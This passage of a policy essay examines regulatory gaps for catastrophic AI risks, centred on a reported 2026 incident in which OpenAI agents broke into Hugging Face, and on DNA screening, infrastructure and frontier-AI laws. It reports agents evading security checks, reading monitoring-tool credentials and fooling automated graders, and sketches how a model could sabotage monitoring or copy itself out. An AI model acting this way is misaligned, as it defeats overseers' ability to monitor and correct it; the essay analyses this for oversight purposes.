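### Reporting duties in Europe and California

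Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. But this duty begins only once a model is on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out, and OpenAI never put the main model on the market.

GPT-5.6 Sol weakens that excuse. If OpenAI was already selling it in Europe, the duty may have covered Sol's part in the attack.

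OpenAI could then dispute that the break-in was "serious". The Act's definition covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure. A regulator might call the break-in serious harm to property, but OpenAI could reasonably disagree, since the affected systems could be repaired.

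California's frontier AI law, SB 53, comes closer. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. The law lists four kinds of incident, and three of them involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

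Some evidence suggests that the Hugging Face incident fits the fourth category. ExploitGym tested hacking and was not designed to provoke deception. Outside investigators found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies. Agents had also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI's network, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert.

But getting past a security barrier is not necessarily deception. OpenAI found that the models had tried to fool the automated graders that scored their work, but it found little sign that they had tried to fool human reviewers. The company could also dispute that the episode had materially increased the risk of catastrophe. MLex concluded that California's rules do not clearly cover incidents that are neither deadly nor seriously damaging, so a report was only arguably required. The New York and Illinois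 laws had not yet taken effect.

Even if both laws applied to the break-in, they probably would not have required OpenAI to report the warning in May. Agents had reached the internet without permission, but they had not yet seriously harmed anyone. Aviation regulators learn a lot from this kind of event, but no law clearly gave AI regulators the same chance.

### Did general law work?

Nguyen and colleagues make the best argument that existing law can deal with incidents like this. They object to calling the agents "rogue" because the word makes a company's decisions look like a mystery about machines. People at OpenAI chose the goals, loosened the rules for some tests, let a test continue after the June alert and restarted the work in July. In their view, these were ordinary management failures, for which companies can be held liable without a new theory of AI.

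This would also make investigators' work easier, because they do not need to understand how a frontier model reasons to ask who approved the restart on 7 July and what that person knew. A state attorney general's office asks similar questions after a factory explosion. Fifteen states had put OpenAI on notice within a fortnight of its disclosure, and that speed also supports this view.

OpenAI's evidence partly supports this argument. When the company repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ordinary ChatGPT customers, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. So the decision to test without those protections probably mattered a lot.

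But OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting the systems around them. In one case, an agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied it and received a reward. An investigator who looked only at managers' decisions might miss that later models could learn the same behavior. That part of the investigation needs people who understand how developers train models.

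The opposing view is that every authority became involved only after the harm had occurred and knew mainly what the companies had chosen to reveal. Nguyen and colleagues accept much of the second point, noting that nearly everything known about the incident came from OpenAI's report and conference talk, a Hugging Face blog post and one outside investigation.

That outside investigation was useful but small. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to carry it out. The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026), which left out all three earlier warnings.

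The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it, so the narrow scope was probably a bigger problem than censorship. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Hawley complained separately that OpenAI had blacked out important details in its own report. OpenAI later fired three safety employees, including one who had been its contact with the outside investigators, and said they had mishandled sensitive information. That may be true, but other employees might now be more cautious about talking to investigators.

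Subpoenas can fix some of this, because they can force a company to hand over internal messages it would rather not publish, but they cannot provide an early warning. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. Wilf-Townsend thought this kind of transparency should ideally come before a serious incident.

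General law might still hold OpenAI to account, and the threat of that may already have changed its behaviour. In August the company said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It is hard to know how much of this was due to the investigators, embarrassment or fear of another attack.

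Existing law failed to prevent the break-in, though. The first warning came 45 days before the intrusion, and no authority appears to have known that anything was wrong. A duty to report near misses would have given a regulator those 45 days to act. The regulator might have wasted them, since OpenAI's own staff saw the June alert and did not think they needed to stop the test. To stop it, the regulator would have needed people able to recognise the danger and the power to halt the test even if the company disagreed.

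## Which catastrophic risks have no regulator clearly in charge?

Britain and the United States have not put one regulator in charge of any of the main catastrophic risks from AI, but public bodies have much more power over some of these risks than others. Many have some power over dangerous germs or critical infrastructure, though they cannot make a developer change its model. Hardly any have a relevant power when a developer uses a model only inside its own company, as OpenAI did with the one that led the Hugging Face break-in.

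The gaps in regulation differ across five possible routes to catastrophe. Someone could use AI to make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. A developer could lose control of a model it is using internally, or AI could speed up AI research until nobody can check the results in time. One widely used model could also fail in many sectors at once.

### Biological misuse

Suppose someone wants to start an epidemic but lacks the training. They ask an AI model for advice, order synthetic DNA from a supplier, make a virus in a laboratory and release it. The model's developer could make it refuse. The supplier could turn down the order, the laboratory could notice what they were using its equipment for, and health agencies could catch the outbreak early.

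The first of these defences is unreliable. In April 2026 the New York Times reported that AI chatbots had told scientists how to buy genetic material and turn it into weapons, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). The chatbots' developers presumably wanted them to withhold those answers. This does not show that a beginner could follow the advice, since laboratory work also takes practical skill.

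In the United States, the health and agriculture departments decide which laboratories may hold the most dangerous germs, and the FBI investigates suspected plots. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive inspects laboratories that work with dangerous germs. The *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a UK government progress report from July, divides the remaining work among several departments. The technology department led on responsible innovation, including DNA screening; a counter-proliferation centre led on keeping biological weapons out of the wrong hands; and the UK Health Security Agency led on spotting outbreaks. Within weeks of the report, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, disbanded the technology department.

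Britain has also set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in support from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), it will first work on early detection, vaccines and treatments. The lab is an independent non-profit, not a regulator, so it could help Britain withstand an AI-assisted attack but could not order OpenAI or Anthropic to fix a model.

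### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

DNA suppliers are well placed to stop an attacker, because even someone with excellent advice may still need the DNA. A supplier that screens its orders checks who the customer is and compares the requested sequence with a database of dangerous ones. If it finds a match, it can ask what the customer wants the DNA for, then refuse the order or report it.

American policy on nucleic acid screening has changed several times. The government first issued voluntary guidance in 2010, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI made screening a condition of federal research funding. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), President Trump's administration revoked those requirements in mid-2025 and left the future of screening uncertain.

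The White House issued a replacement on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from approved suppliers. To qualify, suppliers must:

- put every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) through a screening system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
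- check who their customers are
- report flagged orders to the federal authorities
- keep records for at least eight years

A researcher who breaks the policy's rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in the customer's laboratory. New machines will have to block any job that a verified screening system has not authorised.

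The policy's main weakness is that it covers only people who take federal money. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals are exempt, as NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* A supplier with both federally and privately funded customers may decide to screen everyone, but one that sells only to privately funded customers has little reason to pay for screening. The rules will not be fully in force until October 2027, and a future president could change them.

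Scientists have found other gaps, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that someone could divide an order into pieces too short for screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rules do not cover the many benchtop machines already in laboratories, and that people can alter a germ without ordering DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change real progress, but said NIST had a lot to do in a short time, with no guarantee of funding.

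AI may also make screening less effective. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* explains that most systems look for sequences that resemble known threats. An AI tool could redesign a dangerous sequence so that it looks unfamiliar but is still dangerous.

Responsibility for the American system is also divided. NIST tests the screening systems, and the health department keeps the list of approved suppliers in coordination with the agriculture department, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The FBI is among the authorities that receive reports of suspicious orders. This division could work well for federally funded research, but none of these agencies has to make sure that anyone screens private orders.

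Congress could close this gap, and bills are pending in both chambers. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers, signed an open letter in June calling on Congress to make screening mandatory. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) lists regulatory capture among the dangers, but thinks American rules could spread abroad because foreign suppliers want access to the US market.

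Britain is further behind. Its screening guidance of October 2024 is voluntary, and in July 2026 the UK government gave itself another 12 months to decide whether to make it law. The Star reports that by August ministers were considering changing existing laws to make screening compulsory.

### Attacks on critical infrastructure

Someone with a grudge against their water company might be able to use a capable model to find a way into its control systems. They could then shut off pumps or change how the plant treats the water. A hostile government could do this to many utilities at once, which is probably how such an attack would become a catastrophe.

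The developer could train the model to refuse, and software suppliers could fix the weaknesses before anyone used them. The water company could keep its control systems off the internet and make sure its staff know how to run the plant by hand.

The United States has a lead agency for each of its 16 critical infrastructure sectors. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) leads on water, for example, and the Department of Energy leads on energy. But a lead agency mostly coordinates, advises and assesses risks. It can give orders only if another law lets it.

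Large power stations and transmission lines must meet cybersecurity standards that a separate energy regulator approves. The rules for water systems are much weaker. In March 2023 the EPA told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected water systems. Three states and two water industry groups challenged the instruction in court, a judge suspended it, and the EPA withdrew it that October.

Lead agencies also have gaps in their knowledge of their sectors. In early 2024 the GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed several of them and found that none had determined how widely its sector had adopted NIST's recommended protections against ransomware, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Agencies Failure to Oversee Ransomware Protections Threaten White House Goals*.

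Biden's 2023 order required the lead agencies to assess the risks of AI in their sectors and send the results to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) by January 2024. Later that year, GAO's *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024) compared each of the 17 assessments, which came from nine agencies, with six activities that a good risk assessment should include.

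| Activity | Fully addressed | Partly addressed | Not addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained its method | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Identified uses of AI | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Identified possible risks | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Evaluated the level of risk | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Identified ways to reduce risk | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Matched those ways to particular risks | 0 | 7 | 10 |

The agencies could list uses of AI and general precautions, but none of them evaluated how serious the risks were, which would have required estimating both how much harm an event could do and how likely it was. An assessment for the water sector might mention both AI-assisted hacking and a faulty leak detector without showing which deserved more money. DHS, the only department that received all 17 assessments, could not use them to tell whether hospitals or dams were in more danger.

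The agencies had some excuse, since they had only 90 days. GAO also put much of the blame on DHS's instructions, which left out some of what a good assessment needs. DHS issued a better template in August 2024, but it still had gaps, and GAO recommended that DHS fix them quickly.

In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that had required annual assessments. It is unclear whether the agencies have repeated them since. The agencies wrote the original assessments when AI models were poor at hacking, so even perfect ones would now be badly out of date.

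### How experts handled the cryptography results

Government bodies and outside experts can move much faster than this. They did so in November 2026, when Anthropic reported a new way to attack an important kind of encryption. Banks, hospitals and water companies depend on encryption, so a practical attack on it could cause damage in every sector.

The results concerned post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist future quantum computers. Two of the main American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on mathematical problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in very many dimensions. Unreleased Claude models had found a quantum algorithm for some of these problems. The algorithm is quasi-polynomial, meaning its running time grows much more slowly than an exponential algorithm's as the problem gets bigger.

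Anthropic shared the results with several outside cryptographers on 16 November. On 30 November, the day Anthropic released its papers, the cryptographers published *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) as the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). The next day Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits published *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026), a guide for worried engineers. On 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

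The cryptographers mainly argued that an attack can be a theoretical breakthrough without being a practical threat. The attack's running time is roughly *n* raised to the power of log *n* multiplied by a polynomial in *k*, where *n* is the size of each component of the lattice and *k* is the number of components. This is impressive when *n* grows and *k* stays the same. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* fixed at 256 and increase *k* for more security, which makes the attack much slower.

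The attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, even against the weakest versions of the standards. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) likewise reported that the results weaken the underlying mathematics only slightly.

But CIRG expected the attack to improve, so it advised organisations to use the strongest settings they could and to design systems that let them switch encryption methods quickly. It also urged NIST to standardise more methods based on different mathematics. CIRG still recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because quantum computers far less powerful than the new attack requires could break the older systems. NIST told organisations to speed up the move, citing rapid advances in AI and quantum computing.

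Everyone knew which agency was responsible for the standards, and an established community of experts could judge the results. Anthropic had also provided proofs that a computer could check, so nobody had to take the company's word for the results. A biologist assessing whether a model could help someone make a virus has no evidence as conclusive.

The response also depended on Anthropic choosing to tell outsiders and to give some of them two weeks to prepare. NIST could not have required either. So the case is good evidence that an existing body can have the expertise to handle an AI-related danger, but we can learn little from it about what would happen if a developer kept quiet.

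### Loss of control inside a developer

Before releasing a new model, a developer may give many copies of it access to the company's code, computers and research. If training has left the model with an aim nobody intended, such as avoiding changes to itself, it could weaken the monitoring software it is helping to write, copy itself to an outside computer or pass the aim to its successor. By the time engineers noticed, they might be unable to find and shut down every copy.

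No known incident has gone that far. But OpenAI was slow to shut down the models involved in the Hugging Face incident, even though its agents were apparently trying to do well on a test rather than escape human control permanently.

A developer can test a model for dangerous behaviour before using it internally, limit what it can reach, monitor it and keep a reliable way to switch it off. The developer has good reasons to do all this, since it would probably be the first victim. But it would bear most of the losses from a delay and only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe.

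Sector regulators cannot fill the gap in oversight of AI that developers use internally, because that use may involve no product, customer or activity in the industries they regulate. California receives summaries of the risks from the largest developers' internal use of their models, but it cannot block a model. Government testers in Britain and the United States get access to models only when developers agree.

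Private organizations have done the best outside checks so far. In 2025 Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models, including when it used them internally, was "very low but not negligible". METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed the argument and saw both redacted and unredacted drafts, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

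This is more than any regulator in Britain or the United States appears to have done. But METR has no legal power. If METR had concluded that the model was too dangerous to use internally, Anthropic could have used it anyway. Developers can also choose not to ask for a review.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Developers now use AI to write code, run experiments and suggest improvements to the next model. If each model makes the next one quicker to build, AI could advance faster than the people responsible for checking it can keep up. A safety team that once had six months to study each new generation might have three. Regulators would have the same problem, because in the year it might take to write a rule, AI would advance as much as it used to in two.

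A developer could slow down when research accelerates, or at least tell the government. But it is hard for an outsider to find out how much the research has accelerated.

In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report with a section on automated research. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample and wording. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before it could do all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that much of the evidence was not public.

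By November there was much stronger evidence of acceleration. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI's help with research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, because publishing it could help other developers speed up too.

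That is a reasonable worry, but it means outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. A regulator with legal powers could have seen the evidence in confidence and acted on it.

Five days later, Anthropic filed an amended S-1, the document that an American company files before it sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic said that it had met its own safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies whether a company observes the acceleration or only expects it. Anthropic said it based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

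The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, can ask the company to explain what the threshold means and what follows from meeting it. If an S-1 is misleading on something that matters to investors, the SEC can block the sale of shares. It can also investigate false statements and seek fines, and investors who lose money can sue. Anthropic therefore has a stronger reason to be accurate in a securities filing than in a blog post.

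The SEC protects investors by making companies tell the truth, and it does not decide whether a business is safe for everybody else. If Anthropic accurately disclosed that its research was dangerous, the SEC could not use securities law to make it slow down. It also would not have staff who could tell whether the research was dangerous.

The disclosure rules also depend on a company's finances. A developer that never sells shares to the public does not have to file an S-1, and a developer owned by a much larger company may be too small a part of that company's business for investors to need the details. Anthropic both set the threshold and decided that it had reached it. No public body in the United States decides whether a developer should continue after reaching such a threshold.

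### One model failing in many sectors

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals and banks on the same day. The cause was soon obvious because screens went blue, and most services recovered within days.

A faulty AI model might be harder to notice, because it would keep producing plausible answers. For example, an update could make a popular model slightly worse at detecting missing information. A hospital's summaries might then leave out allergies, and an electricity company's maintenance reports might leave out failed parts. As with the ten banks, each regulator could mistake the shared fault for a local problem, and everyone might switch to the same replacement.

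The developer could prevent much of this by releasing updates gradually and keeping the old version available. Hospitals and utilities could keep a backup and staff who know how to work without AI. Financial regulators have some power over suppliers that many banks share, and the DRCF helps four British regulators share information. But no public body in Britain or the United States appears to keep a record of which essential services rely on the same model, and none can require a developer to release updates gradually in every sector.

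This is probably the least likely of the five routes to cause mass deaths, because most organisations could stop using the model once they understood the problem. Fewer will be able to do so as they replace the people who used to do the work.

| Route | Where someone could stop it | Bodies with partial power | What nobody controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Model's answers, DNA orders, laboratories, outbreak response | US health and agriculture departments, NIST, FBI; UK Health and Safety Executive and health agencies | Whether the model helps, and whether suppliers screen private orders |
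| Attack on infrastructure | Model's answers, software fixes, utilities' defences | Lead agencies, energy and water regulators, CISA, police | Whether the model helps, and how risks compare across sectors |
| Loss of control inside a developer | Tests, limits on access, monitoring, shutdown | California's emergency services office; British and American government testers, by consent | Whether the developer may use the model internally |
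| AI that speeds up AI research | Limits on automated research, independent checks, a pause | SEC, for disclosures to investors | How fast a developer goes, and whether it continues past its own threshold |
| One model failing in many sectors | Gradual updates, backups, trained staff | Each sector's regulator, plus financial regulators for critical suppliers | How many essential services depend on one model, and how its developer updates it |

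US export controls could interrupt the first two routes by taking a model off the market, as they did in June 2026, but they are a doubtful and temporary remedy.

NIST's role is growing in several of these areas. It maintains encryption standards, will verify DNA screening systems and houses CAISI, which tests frontier models. Giving NIST this work is sensible because it is a respected technical body. But it has little power to compel private companies, and its new DNA screening duties depend on whether it gets funding.

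### Would it be enough to defend everything else?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists sceptical of claims of imminent AI catastrophe, have a good reply to this in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that looking for someone to control the model is largely a mistake, because a model often cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

Their example is a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a dangerous link. The text may look like ordinary marketing, and the harmful part is the link, which the attacker can add later. A model that refuses to write persuasive emails frustrates honest users and barely slows criminals, who can disguise the request or use another model. Email filters and web browsers are better placed to stop the attack. On this view, the main defences belong downstream of the model, where existing agencies already work.

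The argument for downstream defence is strongest for attacks on infrastructure. A water company that keeps its control systems off the internet is safer whichever model an attacker uses, including an open-weight model that no developer can switch off. Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. Organisations can respond to the cryptography results, for example, by changing their encryption, without anyone regulating Claude. But downstream defence needs an agency that can require it, and the EPA's modest attempt to do so for water failed.

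It also applies quite well to the failure of one model across many sectors. A hospital with a tested backup does not need to know why the model went wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about dependence on a few models, and in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they recommend making society more resilient instead of restricting who can have powerful AI. Still, a hospital can't tell whether the electricity company is relying on the same backup, so somebody has to look at the system as a whole.

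For biological misuse, the argument is about half right. DNA screening is a downstream defence that works equally well whether someone learned from an AI model or a textbook. But it has too many gaps to be the only defence, and a single failure could kill a very large number of people. Context is also less of a problem here than with phishing, because few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a dangerous virus spread more easily, and most of them work in specialised laboratories. A developer could reserve that kind of help for customers it has checked, with little inconvenience to anyone else.

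Loss of control inside a developer is different because a defence can be outside the model but still inside the company. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends well-established precautions, such as giving AI systems only the access they need and monitoring what they do. These would probably help a great deal, but only the developer can apply them to its own research systems, and no existing agency can make it do so. Outsiders can sometimes protect themselves. Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it, but agents had already run their own code on Hugging Face's servers.

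No downstream defence protects against the acceleration of AI research itself. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably answer that a better model does little until people learn to use it, and that hospitals, companies and governments take years to change. This is a fair point about most of the economy, and slow adoption may give many regulators more time than the pace of research suggests. But AI developers start using a new model immediately, and criminals can try one without going through an approval process like a hospital's.

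## Could the gaps be closed without a single AI regulator?

Most of the gaps could probably be closed without a single AI regulator, but only if a legislature gives some public body new powers over developers. That body could sit inside an existing agency, and it would not need to oversee every use of AI. More money and better coordination would help existing regulators deal with banks, hospitals and online platforms, but would not give anyone the power to stop a developer from using or releasing a dangerous model.

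| Remedy | What it could add | What would still be missing | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| More money and cooperation for existing regulators | Staff, money, some shared information | Power over developers | Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum |
| Technical institute without powers | Staff who can judge a frontier model | Power to demand information or stop a model | Britain and the United States |
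| Frontier AI office inside an existing agency | Power over developers, access to information | Power to block a model, in New York's version | New York, from January 2027 |
| Rules for large developers as companies | Coverage of training and internal use | A capable supervisor | Partly in California and New York |
| Outside evaluators inside developers | Information and people who can judge it | Power to act, secure independence | Anthropic and OpenAI |
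| Single statutory regulator | Potentially all five conditions | Experienced staff, a track record | The EU's AI Office comes closest |

### More money and closer cooperation

The regulators who testified in February 2026 mostly favoured building on the existing system. Mary-Ann Stephenson of the EHRC told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government should first give existing regulators enough money, including for working together. Ofcom's Andrew Breeze was open to a coordinating body but wanted it to delegate anything within Ofcom's expertise back to Ofcom.

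Bigger budgets for existing regulators would be cheap and could help quickly, though regulators would naturally prefer them to a new rival. Doubling the EHRC's budget would cost £17.1 million a year and would pay for many more cases like the Uber Eats driver's.

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum is the obvious place for regulators to cooperate. If a faulty update to one model affected both a bank and a hospital, the FCA could raise the problem there, but the medicines regulator and the hospital inspectors are not members. A larger forum would help all of them see that they were dealing with the same fault, but they would then have to ask the developer to fix it, because the forum has no powers of its own.

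Cooperation does not produce rules either. Data protection and equality law had always applied to live facial recognition, but Stephenson pointed out that the technology came into use in 2016 and that the government was only now looking at how to regulate it.

Britain has also tried adding a central advisory body. In 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethics, studied the public sector's use of AI and concluded that Britain did not need a new regulator. But it doubted that existing ones could cope without central guidance, according to Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI “regulatory assurance body”*. It supported a plan to give the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation a basis in law, which would have protected the centre's independence, but the government never did this. In 2024 the government turned the centre into a unit of the technology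 department, which Andy Burnham disbanded two years later.

Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who has proposed a small AI Authority to coordinate the regulators, writes in *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now* that multiple regulators without AI expertise "look like no competent regulator at all". This is unfair to the financial regulators and the FDA, which have done a good deal of work on AI in their own industries, but it is closer to the truth for frontier models.

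### Technical institutes without powers

Governments have put more money into testing than into coordination. In October 2026 Britain gave the AI Security Institute an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is 12 times the size of the fund Britain set up in 2024 to prepare all its regulators for AI. The institute has over a hundred technical experts, which largely solves the problem of finding staff who can judge a frontier model.

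Ministers do listen to the institute. In September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament about one of its findings in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026). The length of the hacking tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and the newest models were well ahead of that trend. On 29 November the institute wrote to the prime minister that AI might start to advance faster than people's ability to control it, and Burnham read part of the letter to MPs the next day. An institute with no powers can therefore change what a government worries about.

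The American equivalent, CAISI, has a less settled role. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025 and also gave it the job of guarding American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. CAISI may find it hard to be independent when it both tests companies' products and defends their interests abroad.

A reasonable argument for leaving these institutes without powers is that a developer's engineers may show them embarrassing test results that they would hide from a regulator. Pilots likewise report their own mistakes to NASA partly because NASA does not punish them. But voluntary cooperation is least reliable when a developer has most to lose. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that such cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

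Parliament could give the institute a legal right to test models and let another body decide what to do about the results. Developers would be less candid once they knew that body would see the results. That is probably an acceptable drawback, since the alternative is to learn about a dangerous model only if its developer chooses to disclose it.

### New York's office for frontier AI

New York is about to put a frontier AI office inside an existing agency. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets up the office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The office can make its own rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It will also evaluate large developers and publish annual reports, as *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025)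 explains.

The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the department gains direct authority over large AI developers operating in New York, whatever industries they serve. So a financial regulator will have some power over the developer itself, which British financial regulators lack.

Developers will have to report a qualifying safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. If they fail to report or make false statements, New York's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. To limit duplication, the office may accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*.

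An existing agency has lawyers, investigators and experience of defending its decisions in court. New York's Department of Financial Services has also regulated a new technology before, when it introduced a licence for cryptocurrency businesses in 2015. Some of those businesses stopped serving New Yorkers instead of applying, but a frontier AI developer would find it much harder to give up customers on Wall Street.

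The danger is that the agency will judge AI in terms of its older responsibilities. It was formed in 2011 by merging two departments, one of which, the insurance department, had decided in 2000 that many credit default swaps were not insurance. That decision made sense to insurance lawyers, but it helped leave AIG's swaps without proper supervision.

The office is also weaker than legislators first intended. The bill they passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offenders. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that they bring it closer to California's law. The amendments removed the ban and the largest fines, and the highest fine for a first violation is now less than OpenAI's average stock award for one employee.

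The law defines an incident much as California's does, judging by IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. As in California, OpenAI could therefore dispute whether something like the Hugging Face break-in qualified.

In California, the emergency services office, which mostly prepares for earthquakes and wildfires, instead receives the developers' reports, and the attorney general enforces the law. This was quick to set up because it needed no new institution. But an emergency planner who receives a developer's summary of the risks from using a model internally may be unable to judge whether the summary is sound. New York's office at least has the job of evaluating developers, though nobody yet knows how many people it will hire with the expertise to do that.

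### Regulating developers as companies

Whichever body has the powers, the law has to define whom it covers. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover large developers as companies instead of particular models or uses. Dean Ball is the former Trump adviser who later complained about the government's informal licensing of new models.

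California's legislature had tried to cover models with SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. It applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. That autumn OpenAI released its o1 models, which improved their answers by spending more time on each question. The smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many larger models at writing code, but its training almost certainly took too few calculations for the bill to cover it.

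The computing power used in training is also hard to measure. If a developer uses one model to write millions of practice problems for the next, it is unclear whether the computing power used to write them should count towards the new model's total. The same question arises when a training run fails halfway and has to start again. Any answer would do, but legislators would have to specify one for each such case, and companies could then arrange their work to stay just below the threshold.

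Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather base the threshold on something like a company's total annual spending on AI research. In 2025 they counted five to ten American firms at the frontier. Start-ups would be exempt, while the rules could apply to everything a company above the threshold did, including how it protected its research secrets and whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems.

The model that led the 2026 Hugging Face break-in was never on sale, so a law about products or uses would have been hard to apply to it. A law regulating OpenAI as a company would have covered the model from the first day of training.

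The paper cites banking and insurance, where governments have long supervised companies because their products change too fast to regulate one by one. AIG is a counterexample, because its supervisor covered the whole group and still did not understand its credit default swaps. Supervising the right company does little good if the supervisor cannot judge what it finds. The paper deliberately leaves open how strict the rules should be.

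A spending threshold would also miss a small company that adapted a powerful open-weight model for hacking. California and New York compromise by applying their strictest duties to companies with both high revenue and a model above a computing threshold. This is simpler to administer than SB 1047 would have been, but it still depends partly on counting calculations.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

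Developers have meanwhile started giving outsiders access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access similar to its employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The following month OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

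Placing evaluators with an AI company's engineers could improve access to information more than any other remedy now in use, and it costs taxpayers nothing. An evaluator at OpenAI might have learned in May that the company's agents were reaching the internet, two months before the public did.

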